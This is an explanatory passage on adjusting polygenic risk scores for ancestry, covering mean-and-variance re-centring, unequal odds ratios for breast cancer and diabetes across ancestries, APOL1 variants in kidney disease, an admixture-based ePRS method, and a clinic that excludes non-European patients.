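The researchers estimated the α's and β's from participants in All of Us. Suppose two people both have a raw score of 1.2. If one has a μ of 0.8 and a σ of 0.2, their z is 2.0, which is above a top-5% cut-off of 1.645. If the other has a μ of 1.0 and a σ of 0.25, their z is 0.8, which is below it.

An earlier version of the method adjusted only the mean, which is not enough if scores vary more in some ancestries. In a group with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, about 10% of people would exceed the cut-off meant for the top 5%. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* reports that adjusting both the mean and the variance removed the main differences between ancestries in a type 2 diabetes score.

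The adjustment makes the share of people flagged similar across ancestries, but it does not make the flag equally informative, because it doesn't change how people of the same ancestry rank against each other. In the data that Lennon and colleagues used to check the scores, European women with a high breast cancer score had 2.47 times the odds of the disease compared with those without one, while the odds ratio for African American women was only 1.61. If the risk without a high score were 10% in both groups, the risk with a high score would be about 22% for European women and 15% for African American women. The corresponding odds ratios for type 2 diabetes were 4.21 and 2.55. Type 1 diabetes was an exception, with a higher estimate in African Americans, although both estimates were imprecise.

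Re-centring erases any real differences in average risk between ancestries. It also gives no absolute risk, and eMERGE reports each score only as "high risk" or "not high risk". For breast cancer, a separate calculator combines the score with other risk factors. If such a calculator assumed the European odds ratio for everyone, it would exaggerate the risk of African American women with high scores.

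Re-centring also cannot add variants that are missing from a score. For kidney disease, eMERGE added the missing high-risk versions of the gene APOL1, which improve prediction in people of African ancestry.

In *Admixture-informed polygenic risk reporting using the ePRS framework*, Huang, Kurniansyah and colleagues (2026) object that principal components differ between datasets and can miss the ancestry of particular DNA segments. They instead calculate the score expected from a person's ancestry proportions. If the average score is 1.4 in one ancestral population and 1.0 in another, someone with 80% of their ancestry from the first and 20% from the second has an expected score of 1.32. A raw score of 1.5 is 0.18 higher than expected for that person.

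They report this difference separately from the expected score, which they interpret as a person's baseline genetic risk from ancestry. But the expected score uses the same weights as the raw score, so it contains any errors from population stratification or poor markers. The difference between the raw and expected scores predicted traits about as well as a score adjusted for principal components.

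Some clinics exclude patients instead of adjusting the score. *Integrating Polygenic Scores into Multifactorial Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* describes an Austrian programme that excluded samples from patients of non-European or uncertain ancestry because its score came from European data. This protects those patients from a misleading result, but only patients of European ancestry can benefit from the score.
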